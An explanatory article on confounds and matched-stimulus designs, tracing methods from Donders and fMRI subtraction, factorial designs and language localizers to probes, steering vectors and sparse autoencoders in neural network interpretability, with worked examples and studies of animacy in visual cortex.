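# Matched-stimulus experimental design, from cognitive neuroscience to neural network interpretability

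## What a confound is when brains and neural networks are studied through their responses

In a matched-stimulus design, the experimenter assembles two sets of pictures, sentences or sounds that differ in one property and are as alike as possible in others, then compares the responses they produce. Cognitive neuroscientists use such designs to find out what an area of the brain responds to. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of artificial neural networks, make similar claims about what the components of language and image models respond to. Both fields face the difficulty that properties seldom vary one at a time.

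A confound is a property that varies with the one under study, so that either could explain the result. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the example of a researcher who records brain activity while a participant looks at apples, and searches for a response that represents ripeness. Colour is a confound if the red apples in the set tend to be ripe and the green ones do not, because a response to colour alone will then look like a response to ripeness. Pohl and colleagues recommend using a species of apple that may be green even when ripe, so that the researcher can vary colour and ripeness independently.

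Ripeness is the target in this experiment. Colour is a nuisance property, meaning a named property other than the target that may act as a confound. In a study of language, text length is often a nuisance property. Whether a nuisance property confounds the results depends on the stimuli (the inputs shown to a brain or given to a network). Matched stimuli are sets that differ in the target and are equal, as far as possible, in named nuisance properties. They may still differ in properties the researcher didn't name. For example, a researcher who has matched apples for colour may still have chosen ripe ones that are larger.

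### Recording responses and reading them

Functional MRI, the most common way of recording from the human brain without surgery, measures neural activity indirectly by tracking blood oxygen. The signal rises because the supply of oxygenated blood exceeds consumption (*What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?*). The scanner divides the brain into voxels, which are millimetre-scale cuboids (*Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*). Electrodes can record from single neurons. In a neural network, the counterpart of these recordings is the activation, the list of numbers that the network computes internally for a given input. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) treats voxel activity and the activations of a network's hidden units as two examples of an "internal state".

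Neural networks are easier to study than brains in some ways, because researchers can read every unit exactly, repeat a run as often as they like and change any intermediate value. None of this removes a confound, which comes from the choice of stimuli and will be present even in a perfect recording.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. The method began in neuroscience. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) define it for both brains and networks as a supervised model that finds the best mapping between a system's activations and a set of features the researcher has defined independently of the system.

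A direction is a vector in activation space that a researcher treats as representing a concept. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a common way to compute one, which is to average the activations over inputs that show the concept and subtract the average over inputs that show its opposite.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the vector has dimensions, and each entry is called an SAE feature. Training uses no concept labels, so the researcher has to name each feature afterwards, for instance by comparing its average activity on two sets of texts.

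Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a network's activations while it runs, to change its output. If adding a "happiness" direction makes the text more cheerful, researchers take this as evidence that the direction is related to happiness.

Activation patching copies activations from one input's run into another's. In the procedure described in *Negative Before Positive* (2026), the researcher picks a clean and a corrupted input that differ in a controlled way, runs the network on the corrupted one, and replaces the activations at one layer with those from the clean run. If the clean output returns, that layer matters for the behaviour. The researcher has to match the two inputs on other properties, because if the clean input is also longer, the copied activations carry information about its length too.

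### The difference of two means, worked through

Suppose that each apple produces a response h, which may be a list of voxel readings or the activations of a network layer, and that

h = T·v_T + N·v_N

Here T is 1 for a ripe apple and 0 for an unripe one, and N is 1 for a red apple and 0 for a green one. The vector v_T is the change that ripeness makes to the response, and v_N is the change that redness makes. Half of the apples are ripe. A share ρ of the ripe apples are red, and the same share of the unripe apples are green. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) uses the same model, with random noise added, to simulate what happens to probes.

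Among the ripe apples the mean response is v_T + ρ·v_N. Among the unripe ones, where only a share 1 − ρ are red, it is (1 − ρ)·v_N. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives

v_T + ρ·v_N − (1 − ρ)·v_N = v_T + (2ρ − 1)·v_N

With 100 apples the counts are as follows.

| Apple | Response h | Number at ρ = 0.9 | Number at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ripe, red | v_T + v_N | 45 | 25 |
| ripe, green | v_T | 5 | 25 |
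| unripe, red | v_N | 5 | 25 |
| unripe, green | 0 | 45 | 25 |

At ρ = 0.9 the difference of means is v_T + 0.8·v_N, so a direction that the researcher labels "ripeness" also contains most of the colour response. At ρ = 0.5 the difference is v_T alone. Red apples in the balanced set still produce the colour response, but they are equally common in both groups, so colour adds the same amount to each mean and cancels. Adding a thousand apples with the same imbalance as the first set would reduce random noise but leave the 0.8 unchanged, because the formula does not depend on the number of apples.

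A score can predict perfectly and still be confounded. Suppose v_T and v_N are orthogonal unit vectors, and each apple is scored by projecting its response onto the direction found at ρ = 0.9. Ripeness adds 1 to the score and redness adds 0.8, so ripe apples score 1 or 1.8, unripe apples score 0 or 0.8, and every ripe apple outranks every unripe one. The usual measure of such a ranking is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here it is 1, even though painting a green apple red would raise its score 80% as much as ripening would. Klein makes this argument for any score of the form T + αN with α between 0 and 1.

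The same gap appears in a real language model. Klein trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B to tell biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses. Gender agreed with occupation in 90% of the training texts. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.998. Among the probes with an AUROC within 0.01 of that, changing only the person's gender moved the "occupation" score by 9% to 42% of the distance between the two occupations. For probes trained on texts with gender balanced across occupations, the net shift stayed within 8% in either direction.

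The confound is more damaging when v_T is zero, meaning the system does not respond to ripeness at all. The difference of means at ρ = 0.9 is then 0.8·v_N, which is purely a colour direction, yet it still predicts ripeness with an AUROC of 0.9. Reporting it as a ripeness direction would be a spurious concept claim, which is a claim that a system represents a concept when a correlated property explains the evidence.

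Image models provide less artificial examples. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties occur together almost exclusively in pictures of men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that Erogullari and colleagues found that the directions for "beard" and "necktie" nearly coincide in this dataset, and that steering an image generator towards neckties also adds facial hair such as a moustache.

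*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a text experiment that created the confound on purpose. For ten concepts, the researchers built two training sets of equal size, one with natural topic proportions and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. On the skewed set, a steering vector computed as a simple difference in means had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Its score on a steering benchmark fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the drop.

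In the example, v_T and v_N are at right angles, which hides a limit of balancing. If they overlap, a balanced set still recovers v_T exactly, but a score along v_T changes with colour because part of v_N points the same way. In Klein's simulation with balanced training, the effect of a nuisance edit on the score grew by more than 0.8 of the gap between the classes as the overlap increased, while the AUROC of ordinary probes changed by at most 0.03. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls such directions entangled and cites a case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Better stimuli cannot remove the overlap, because it is a property of the system being studied.

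### Four remedies

Matching holds the nuisance property constant across the comparison. If the researcher pairs each ripe apple with an unripe one of the same colour, the difference within every pair is v_T, with no contribution from colour. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes the same geometry for pairs of statements. In the ideal case, the differences within pairs lie along the target's own direction, even where a correlated feature would lead an ordinary classifier to a different one. However, matching limits generality, because a study that uses only green apples does not show whether the result holds for red ones.

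Crossing the properties means including every combination of them, as in the right-hand column of the table, which neuroscientists call a factorial design. It separates the two effects and can also show whether one depends on the other. If redness strengthens the response to ripeness, the model gains a term T·N·w. The difference of means then gains ρ·w, which is still half of w even at ρ = 0.5. To detect this dependence, a researcher has to compare all four cells rather than only the two means.

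Statistical adjustment leaves the stimuli unchanged and fits a regression with both properties as predictors. In the example, it recovers v_T even at ρ = 0.9, because colour and ripeness disagree in ten of the apples. At ρ = 1 there are no such apples, so no analysis can separate v_T from v_N.

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, applied this remedy to 256 visual concepts in an image-and-text model. Replacing differences of means with jointly estimated effects reduced the typical overlap between concept directions from 0.171 to 0.111, where 0 means that all directions are at right angles. They then trained the model's outputs to separate the concepts further, which reduced the overlap to 0.057. Yet plain group means were still better at detecting whether a concept was present in a picture, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.868 for the full method. This is expected because sky helps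 to detect aeroplanes as long as the test pictures show aeroplanes in the sky. A researcher who selects directions by accuracy may therefore select the confounded ones. Adjustment can also control only for what is labelled, which in this study means the 256 concepts.

The remaining remedy is to intervene on the system itself, by stimulating or silencing neurons in a brain, or by steering or patching a network. An intervention can show that a response affects behaviour, which no choice of stimuli can do, but it is less informative about which property the response represents. For example, steering with v_T + 0.8·v_N pushes the system towards both ripe and red, and either may cause a change in the output.

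### Decoded, represented, used

Researchers often confuse three claims about a property: that an observer can decode it from a system's responses, that the system represents it, and that the system uses it.

Decoding is the weakest of these, because it requires only that the responses carry enough information for an outside model to predict the property. Ivanova and colleagues mention a standing warning among neuroscientists about "decoding from the retina". All the visual information the brain gets about an object passes through the eye, so a powerful enough decoder could identify the object from retinal signals, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects. Many researchers use only linear probes for this reason, assuming that a later stage of processing could read out the same information just as simply.

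The meaning of "represents" is less settled. Baker and colleagues found three conceptions in use across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy: a state that carries information about something, a state that carries relevant information in a format the system could use, and a state that the system does use. For questions about confounds, the most helpful definitions are those of Pohl and colleagues, who measure how a response r depends on the target and on other properties. Written with T and N, three of their quantities are

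- sensitivity: I(T; r) / H(T)
- sensitivity with the nuisance held fixed: I(T; r | N) / H(T | N)
- invariance: 1 − I(N; r | T) / H(r | T)

H stands for entropy, the uncertainty about a variable. I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The bar means "given". Each quantity runs from 0 to 1.

The system that responds only to colour has r equal to 1 for red and 0 for green. If ρ is 0.9, its sensitivity to ripeness is 0.53, high enough that a decoding study might publish it. Among apples of one colour, however, r never changes, so its sensitivity to ripeness with colour held fixed is 0. Its invariance to colour is also 0. A claim of representation needs these last two tests, and their reliability is limited by the list of nuisance properties they use. Pohl and colleagues warn that the results can mislead when the analysis omits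 a relevant feature.

Whether a brain or network uses a piece of information is a causal question, and being able to decode the information doesn't settle it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Ivanova and colleagues describe a similar result in neural networks, where probes could read out a property that the researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs and that therefore had no bearing on the task.

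Evidence of use comes from interventions. Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons in MT, an area of the monkey brain that responds to motion, and the animals' reports shifted towards the direction of motion to which those neurons responded most strongly. Pohl and colleagues count this among the stronger kinds of evidence, because the stimulus stayed the same and only the neural response changed.

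Even a clear effect can leave a component's function uncertain. When researchers briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along. They point to a parallel in language models, where later components partly compensate when a researcher removes an attention head (a unit that moves information between words). The size of an effect therefore depends on how the rest of the system reacts as well as on the part the researcher altered.

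## How neuroscience isolates one property: subtraction, factorial designs and localizers

Psychologists compared closely matched tasks long before brain scanning existed. In 1868 the physiologist Donders, in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The speed of mental processes"), compared such tasks to time the steps of a decision. His simplest task had one stimulus and one response. In a harder task, several stimuli could appear and the participant responded to only one of them, which meant identifying it first. In the hardest, each stimulus had its own response, so the participant also had to choose a response. If these tasks took 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds, subtraction would give 40 milliseconds for identifying the stimulus and 50 for choosing the response.

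Petersen, Fox and colleagues (1988) applied the same logic to brain images in *Positron emission tomographic studies of the cortical anatomy of single-word processing*. They used positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer through the blood, to measure blood flow while people processed single words that they saw or heard. Subtracting the image for one task from the image for a slightly more demanding one leaves a map of what the extra demand added. In a follow-up, *Positron emission tomographic studies of the processing of single words* (1989), the team reported visual or auditory areas for merely taking in words, motor and premotor areas for speaking, and further areas for tasks with "semantic or attentional demands". The subtraction cannot separate these last two demands, because a task that makes people think about a word's meaning usually takes more attention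 as well.

One response to this problem is to use a closer control. *Activation of extrastriate and frontal cortical areas by visual words* (1990) compared real words with letter-like shapes, nonsense strings of letters, and pseudowords that follow English spelling rules. Some visual areas responded to both words and pseudowords but not to the letter strings or shapes, so lines on a screen or letters alone could not explain the response. A left frontal area responded to words but not to pseudowords, and the researchers linked that area to meaning.

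### Pure insertion and the factorial answer

Even with a closely matched control, subtraction depends on pure insertion, the assumption that a researcher can add a mental step to a task without changing the steps already there. In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) argued that this assumption does not hold for the brain. They also pointed out that researchers can test it if they use a factorial design. In their experiment, they varied whether participants had an object to recognise and whether they had to retrieve a name. Recognising objects activated inferotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain involved in vision, and did so much more strongly when participants also retrieved the object's name. Retrieving a name did not activate the region by itself.

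The following invented responses of one brain area show the same pattern.

| | Viewing | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 10 | 10 |
| Objects | 12 | 18 |

A main effect is the effect of one property averaged over the levels of the other. An interaction is the amount by which the effect of one property changes across the levels of the other.

- main effect of objects: (12 + 18)/2 − (10 + 10)/2 = 5
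- main effect of naming: (10 + 18)/2 − (10 + 12)/2 = 3
- interaction: (18 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 6

Suppose a researcher runs only two of the four conditions, naming objects and viewing objects, finds a difference of 6, and concludes that the area retrieves names. Another laboratory runs the same comparison with coloured shapes, finds a difference of 0, and concludes that the area has nothing to do with names. Both measurements are correct, but neither comparison alone shows that the area responds a little to objects and considerably more to objects that people are naming.

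As with the apples, each main effect contains half of the interaction, which is why naming has a main effect of 3 although it adds nothing to the response to shapes. Friston, Price and colleagues recommended the main effect as the best measure of what a mental component does independently of other components. With numbers like these, the main effect would be misleading, so it is safer to look at the interaction first.

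An interaction also needs interpreting. The 1996 paper interpreted its result as evidence that the inferotemporal region helps retrieve names when people name objects. But people may simply look harder at an object they have to name, which would strengthen the region's visual response without involving it in language. A ceiling on the blood-flow signal can also produce an interaction, but it would make the combined response smaller than expected, and here the response was larger.

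Friston (1998), in *Imaging neuroscience*, applied the argument to results like those of the word studies. If a visual area responds more to words than to strings in an invented font, researchers might label it a "word-form area". But people tend to sound out words silently as they see them, so the area might respond to any string of letters, with higher regions boosting its response when the string has a pronunciation. To test this, Friston proposed a design that crosses stimulus type (letter strings or single characters) with silent naming (present or absent). He also suggested inhibiting the higher regions with magnetic stimulation. If the area then no longer distinguished words from other strings, it would still be necessary for reading, but calling it a word-form area would be too simple.

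Pure insertion is sometimes a reasonable assumption. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* studied a patient with a selective loss of short-term memory for speech sounds and concluded that subtraction logic works "at least in the domain of phonological short-term memory", but left open whether it holds for processing meaning. Psychologists also use the absence of interactions. With the method in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), they look for pairs of factors whose effects on reaction time add up, and take this as a sign that the factors act on separate stages of processing.

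By 2011 factorial designs had become routine. Friston and Price wrote in *Modules and brain mapping* (2011) that their unit had not used a design with fewer than two factors for nearly a decade. They called it "our first misconception" to think that, when one task adds a process to another, the extra activation can be attributed to that process.

### Several task pairs, graded stimuli and repetition

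A conjunction design avoids relying on pure insertion in a different way, by using several pairs of tasks that share one difference. The researcher looks for areas that are activated in every comparison. Price and Friston (1997), in *Cognitive Conjunction*, studied name retrieval by having people name words, objects, letters and colours. They found common activation in parts of the left temporal and frontal lobes, the left thalamus and the cerebellum. The area in the table above would not qualify, since naming adds nothing to its response to coloured shapes. The baselines can be less exact than in an ordinary subtraction, because an extra difference in one pair does not affect the result if the other pairs lack it. However, the procedure does not remove a confound that is present in every pair. If naming always takes more effort than the baseline, areas that respond to effort will also appear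 in the conjunction.

For some years, widely used software for conjunction analysis tested whether there was an effect in at least one comparison, while its users often believed they had shown an effect in all of them. If four independent comparisons contain no effect, the chance that all four p-values fall below 0.47 is 0.47⁴, or about 0.05. The test could therefore report a significant conjunction when none of the four results was close to significant. *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic* (Nichols, Brett and colleagues, 2005) identified the error and showed that a valid test must use the largest p-value, so that every comparison has to be significant individually.

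Parametric designs vary a property in steps. In an experiment that Friston describes, participants saw words at a fixed rate while the researchers changed only how long each word stayed on the screen, from 150 to 750 milliseconds. The response in visual cortex rose with exposure time but flattened at longer durations. With only two durations, the researchers would have seen the rise but not the flattening.

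A confound can still change along with the property being varied. Friston gives two possible explanations for the curve. The visual response may fade while a word remains in view, or people may pay more attention to words shown very briefly, which would raise the response at short exposures. Activity in the anterior cingulate, a region he linked to attention, was highest at the shortest exposures, so he could not rule out the second explanation. He proposed repeating the experiment with isolated trials, so that participants could not settle into extra alertness.

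Researchers can also cross a factor that varies in steps with a second factor. In another experiment from the same article, participants either repeated a letter they heard or produced a word beginning with it, at several rates. In part of the posterior temporal cortex, activity increased as participants repeated letters faster but decreased as they produced words faster. Averaging over the two tasks would have hidden much of this, because the slopes have opposite signs.

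Adaptation designs use repetition suppression, the brain's tendency to respond less to a stimulus the second time. *Experimental Design*, a set of course slides for the imaging software SPM, illustrates it with famous faces seen for the first and second time. A researcher can test what a brain area distinguishes by showing the same face twice on some trials and two different faces on others. If the response recovers when the face changes, some neurons in the area distinguish the faces. If it stays low when the second picture shows the same face from another angle, the response is invariant to that change in angle.

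Adaptation can reveal differences that subtraction misses. A voxel contains many neurons, and if half of them prefer one face and half prefer the other, the voxel's total response to each face is the same. Subtracting one response from the other gives zero, but showing one face repeatedly and then switching to the other still brings in neurons that have not adapted. Friston's model of responses in auditory cortex predicted that hearing one word would weaken the response to a different word soon after, so researchers have to compare repeated pairs with unrepeated pairs at the same interval, not with single stimuli. People may also pay less attention to something they have just seen, which could weaken the response too.

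### Finding language areas one person at a time

All these designs need a way to find the same area in different people, whose brains vary in shape and layout. A functional localizer finds the area in each person by its responses, using a standard contrast, which is the difference between the responses to two sets of stimuli. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues developed a localizer for language in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language* (2010). Participants read sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords, and the researchers looked for voxels that responded more to the sentences. Researchers have since adapted the idea to language models.

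No voxel showed the effect in more than 18 of the 25 participants, so Fedorenko and colleagues needed individual maps. They overlaid the 25 maps, divided the result into 180 zones, and kept the 16 zones that contained active voxels in at least 20 people. Within each zone, they selected each participant's own active voxels and measured their response in a part of the scan they had not used for the selection. If they had used the same data for both steps, voxels that favoured sentences by chance would have been selected and then seemed to confirm the effect.

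A region also had to respond to sentences more than to a blank fixation screen, and the difference between sentences and nonwords had to appear in new participants and with recorded speech. Ten of the 16 regions passed every test, and the researchers kept three more that narrowly missed one. In all 13, voxels chosen for each participant individually showed a larger difference between sentences and nonwords than voxels chosen from the group average.

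The researchers made the nonwords by breaking the content words of real sentences into syllables and recombining them, matching each nonword to the word it replaced in number of syllables. The words and nonwords did not differ significantly in number of letters or in the frequency of letter pairs. The nonword lists also kept function words such as "the" and "he", so a response to those words alone would largely cancel in the subtraction.

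Attention was harder to equate, because sentences are more interesting than nonsense. In the first experiment, participants only read, which would tend to draw more attention to the sentences. The second added a memory test, in which participants judged whether a given item had appeared in the string they had just read. Nonwords were harder to remember, with 85.5% accuracy against 98.4% for sentences, so they should have demanded more attention. The activation maps looked similar in both experiments. In the apple formula, this is like comparing a set in which 90% of the ripe apples are red with one in which 10% are. The contribution of colour changes from +0.8 to −0.8, so an effect that keeps its sign in both sets is unlikely to come from colour alone.

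Comparing sentences with nonword lists cannot separate word meaning from sentence structure, because sentences have both and nonword lists have almost neither. Fedorenko and colleagues included two more conditions that complete a factorial design.

| | Sentence structure | Scrambled order |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG | BECKY STOP HE THE LEAVES BED LIVE MAXIME'S |
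| Nonwords | THE GOU TWUPED THE VAG ALL LUS RALL | BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES LER CICE FRISTY'S |

Seven of the 13 regions showed significant main effects of both word meaning and structure, and no region showed a significant interaction. Most regions responded most strongly to sentences, least to nonword lists, and in between to the other two conditions. This suggests that the regions process both meaning and structure, but the conclusion is tentative because the conditions do not separate the two cleanly. A scrambled list may contain a fragment such as "the leaves", and a reader of the nonsense sentence can still tell that "twuped" is an action.

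The localizer does not establish that a region responds only to language, since the experiment contained no music, arithmetic or other non-linguistic task. It is meant to identify regions that later experiments can test with such tasks. If a region then responds to both language and music, the same neurons may respond to both, or the region may contain separate groups of neurons that lie close together. Even if none of the 13 regions responds to music, language and music could still share a region that the localizer missed.

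### Matching words, and how long the list becomes

Fedorenko and colleagues could make nonwords with the properties they needed. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, more often have to choose among real words, which differ in many ways at once. Suppose a researcher wants to compare the names of animals with the names of tools. Common words tend to be short, and people recognise them faster than rare ones. If the animal names happen to be more common, a difference in reading time or brain response may not be due to the category. The researcher therefore looks up the length and frequency of each candidate word in a database and selects two sets with similar values. Researchers usually match the frequency of letter pairs too, because it affects how familiar a word looks.

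Researchers often report such matching as no significant difference between the two sets, as Fedorenko and colleagues did for number of letters (p = 0.11). With few items, even a sizeable difference can fail to reach significance, so the means and spread of the two sets are more informative than the p-value.

The list of properties to match can always grow, because any discovery about what affects reading adds another. Cutler (1981) asked in the subtitle of *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance* whether psycholinguists would be able to run any experiments at all in 1990. If an experimenter started with 1,000 possible pairs of an animal name and a tool name, and each matching requirement ruled out half of the remaining pairs, about 31 would be left after five requirements and about one after ten. The remaining words may also be unusual, which is one objection that advocates of natural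 stimuli raise.

Crossing every property soon becomes impractical, because ten properties with two levels each would need 1,024 conditions. Researchers can instead build one or two of the most important properties into the design, match some of the others, and adjust for the rest by regression. Friston and Price give an example of building in a property, with a design that varies word frequency in steps for both pictures and written names.

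## Matched images: does visual cortex respond to category or to shape?

The ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain, helps people recognise objects. Pictures of animals produce a stronger response towards its outer edge, and pictures of inanimate objects do so nearer the middle of the brain. Neuroscientists agree on this pattern but not on its cause. The area may respond to category, meaning whether the pictured thing is animate, or to visual properties that usually accompany the category, such as the curved outlines animals often have or the long, thin shape of many tools.

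An experiment on the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, provides direct evidence that such visual properties matter. The region responded more to ovals with most of their black elements in the top half than to ovals with most of them in the bottom half, although participants recognised neither kind as a face (cited in Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen, 2016, *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*).

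### Luminance, contrast and spatial frequency

Luminance is the brightness of a picture, and contrast is the spread between its dark and light parts. Spatial frequency describes how fine the detail is, so fur has higher spatial frequencies than a smooth ball. Any of these properties can vary with category. *A toolbox and sample object perception data for equalization of natural images* gives the example that pictures of large objects often contain more detail, and therefore more high spatial frequencies, than pictures of small ones.

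Many vision researchers equalise such properties with SHINE, a set of programs that Willenbockel, Sadr and colleagues (2010) released in *Controlling low-level image properties*. One of the programs matches the distribution of grey values. It ranks the pixels of each picture from darkest to lightest and gives each rank a new value from a common list. If a four-pixel picture has the values 10, 40, 90 and 200, and the common list is 35, 60, 95 and 160, the darkest pixel becomes 35, the next 60, and so on. Every picture then has the same mean luminance and contrast.

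Another program matches spatial frequency content across images. Any greyscale picture is a sum of striped patterns of light and dark, each with a spatial frequency, orientation, amplitude (the strength of the stripes) and phase (their position). As *Spatial frequency equalization does not prevent spatial–numerical associations* explains, the program averages the amplitudes over the whole set and rebuilds each picture from those averages and its original phases. The objects usually remain recognisable, because the phases largely determine where the edges fall. Adjusting either the amplitudes or the grey values disturbs the other, so that study alternated between the two adjustments 30 times.

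SHINE has more than 1,350 citations, according to *The SHINIER the Better* (Salvas-Hébert, Dupuis-Roy and colleagues, 2026), which adapted it for Python. SHINE can also distort pictures, so *You won't believe what this guy is doing with the potato*, a collection of photographs of people using objects in normal and odd ways, abandoned it. The collection kept the original photographs, after a check that the two groups had nearly the same mean luminance (146.1 and 145.8).

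Even a perfectly equalised set of images keeps its phases, which preserve the outlines of the objects. Phase scrambling keeps the amplitudes but randomises the phases, leaving a cloudy texture with no visible object. If an area responds more to intact pictures than to scrambled ones, the amplitudes cannot be the reason. But scrambling destroys both the object's shape and its identity, so we cannot tell from this contrast which of the two the area responds to.

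### Texforms

Long, Yu and Konkle (2018), in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, used a texture-synthesis program to make "texforms", which keep an object's local texture and coarse form but lack clear contours and three-dimensional shape. People could not tell which object a texform came from. Texforms still produced the same large-scale division between animals and objects, and between big and small objects, along the entire ventral visual pathway. Measures of curvature predicted the pattern of responses well.

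The experiment shows that the division can arise without anyone recognising a particular animal or object. It may still depend on category, however. Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* that people can still sort unidentifiable texforms into animals and objects, so viewers may have the impression of an animal even when they cannot name it. Visual cortex may also respond to category in addition to texture and coarse form. Testing for that requires pictures that share a shape but differ in category.

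### Snakes, ropes and crossed designs

Proklova and colleagues made such pictures by pairing eight animals with inanimate objects of similar shape, such as a snake with a rope. They used four images of each of the 16 objects and matched luminance and contrast with SHINE. They had judged shape similarity by eye, so they also measured it by having new participants search for one odd picture among 15 identical ones. This search takes longer the more the odd picture looks like the others. Among objects of similar shape, two from the same category looked no more alike, on average, than two from different categories (p = 0.24).

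The researchers analysed brain scans from 17 people. An ordinary localizer, with unmatched pictures, had identified regions that responded more strongly to animals or to inanimate objects, and all of these regions showed the same difference with the matched pictures. Six of the eight pairs showed the difference when analysed individually. The difference between the ladybird and the computer mouse narrowly missed significance, and the snail and bun produced almost no difference, perhaps because people often see snail shells with no animal inside.

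Shape still had a large influence. Proklova and colleagues used search times, as a measure of visual dissimilarity, and category labels to predict how much the brain's responses to two objects would differ. In the animal-preferring region on the underside of the brain, visual dissimilarity was a significant predictor in 64% of voxels, and category was an independent predictor in 33%. These are the percentages of voxels that passed a statistical threshold, so they don't measure how much of the response each property explains.

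In *Dissociations and associations between shape and category representations*, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) varied shape and category independently. Their 54 pictures covered six categories (minerals, animals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports articles and tools) in nine shapes, with one picture for every combination. Sixteen raters judged how similar the objects were in shape and in category, and the two sets of judgements had a correlation of −0.01. In scans of 14 people, early visual areas at the back of the brain reflected shape but not category. Regions further forward that respond to objects, faces, bodies or hands reflected both, and some parietal and frontal regions reflected category alone. Across all 15 regions, those further forward tended to reflect category more strongly relative to shape (correlation 0.76).

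The main category division also differed between brain regions. Ventral regions mainly distinguished animate from inanimate objects, while parietal and frontal regions mainly distinguished objects that people use for a particular action, such as tools and instruments, from everything else. If the study had included only animals and tools, these two divisions would have been the same.

Earlier research had traced category-selective responses to differences in gist statistics, which broadly summarize a picture's layout. They measure the strength of eight orientations at four spatial frequencies in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, giving 512 numbers per picture. *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency* (He, Hung and Cheung, 2020) used 16 animals and 16 tools whose gist statistics did not differ systematically between the two groups. Half of each group were round and half elongated, and the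 researchers filtered the pictures to keep only coarse or only fine detail, so that category, shape and spatial frequency were all crossed.

In 20 participants, all six regions tested kept their preference for animals or tools (p < 0.0001 in each). Shape significantly changed the strength of the response only in the two tool regions, and in opposite directions. A classifier decoded all three properties from every region, but it decoded category best, significantly so in five of the six. The main results also held in 20 other people, who judged the size of the objects instead of watching for repeated pictures. In some animal regions, however, this second group showed a larger category effect for elongated objects than for round ones.

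Gist statistics measure only the strength of orientations and frequencies in each of 16 cells, so they cannot show whether a picture contains an eye or a paw. He and colleagues suggest that people may recognise animals by combinations of features such as a head, a body and four limbs. Those features are also visual, and matching gist or outline does not remove them. Proklova and colleagues acknowledge that features such as eyes could have influenced their results.

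In people blind from birth, who have no visual experience, the inner part of the ventral temporal cortex responds more to the spoken names of large inanimate objects than to those of animals. The same part responds more to large inanimate objects in sighted people. This does not settle the dispute either, because the ventral temporal cortex can also extract shape from touch and sound, so blind people's responses may still reflect the objects' shapes.

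### How much the pictures in a category vary

Differences in how much the pictures within each category vary can also confound a comparison between categories. If the pictures of heads look much alike, the brain's responses to them will tend to be alike too, and heads will seem to have an unusually consistent representation even if the brain does nothing special with them.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Animate Categories Show Higher Cross-Duration Representational Selectivity in Ventral Occipitotemporal Cortex*, examined this possibility in a study of brief glimpses. They analysed responses from 18 people to 256 pictures, shown for either 33 or 500 milliseconds. Four categories were animate (human heads, human bodies, animal faces and whole animals) and four were inanimate (tools, large artefacts, natural objects and buildings). For each category i, they computed

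CI_i = z_ii − (1/7)·Σ z_ij

where z_ij is the correlation, on a transformed scale, between the response to category i seen briefly and the response to category j seen for longer, and the sum runs over the seven other categories. A high score means that a brief glimpse of a category produces a pattern resembling the longer view of that category more than the longer view of others. Animate categories scored higher, by 0.14 to 0.19 depending on how many voxels the analysis included.

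The researchers had matched luminance with SHINE, but this does not equalise shape, texture or the variety of pictures within a category. So they measured visual homogeneity, the average similarity of the pictures within each category, using filters for edges and texture and the early and middle layers of an image-recognition network. Human heads were the most homogeneous category. Homogeneity predicted part of the score, but animate categories still had an advantage of 0.15 when the regression included it. Without human heads, the advantage was 0.13 and homogeneity no longer significantly predicted the score.

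The animate advantage is therefore unlikely to come from homogeneity alone, but the control is weaker than the number of measurements suggests, because homogeneity has only eight values, one for each category, regardless of how many people are scanned. Wang and Lu also found no significant difference in homogeneity between animate and inanimate categories, but their test, which compared the real grouping with shuffled ones, could have detected only a very clear separation. There are only 70 ways to label four of the eight categories as animate, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

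### A mug shaped like a cow

Bracci, Ritchie, Op de Beeck and a colleague later separated being an animal from looking like one in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (2019). Each of their nine sets of pictures contained an animal, an ordinary object and a version of the object that resembled the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. A system that groups pictures by animacy would place the cow-shaped mug with the ordinary mug, while one that groups them by appearance would place it with the cow.

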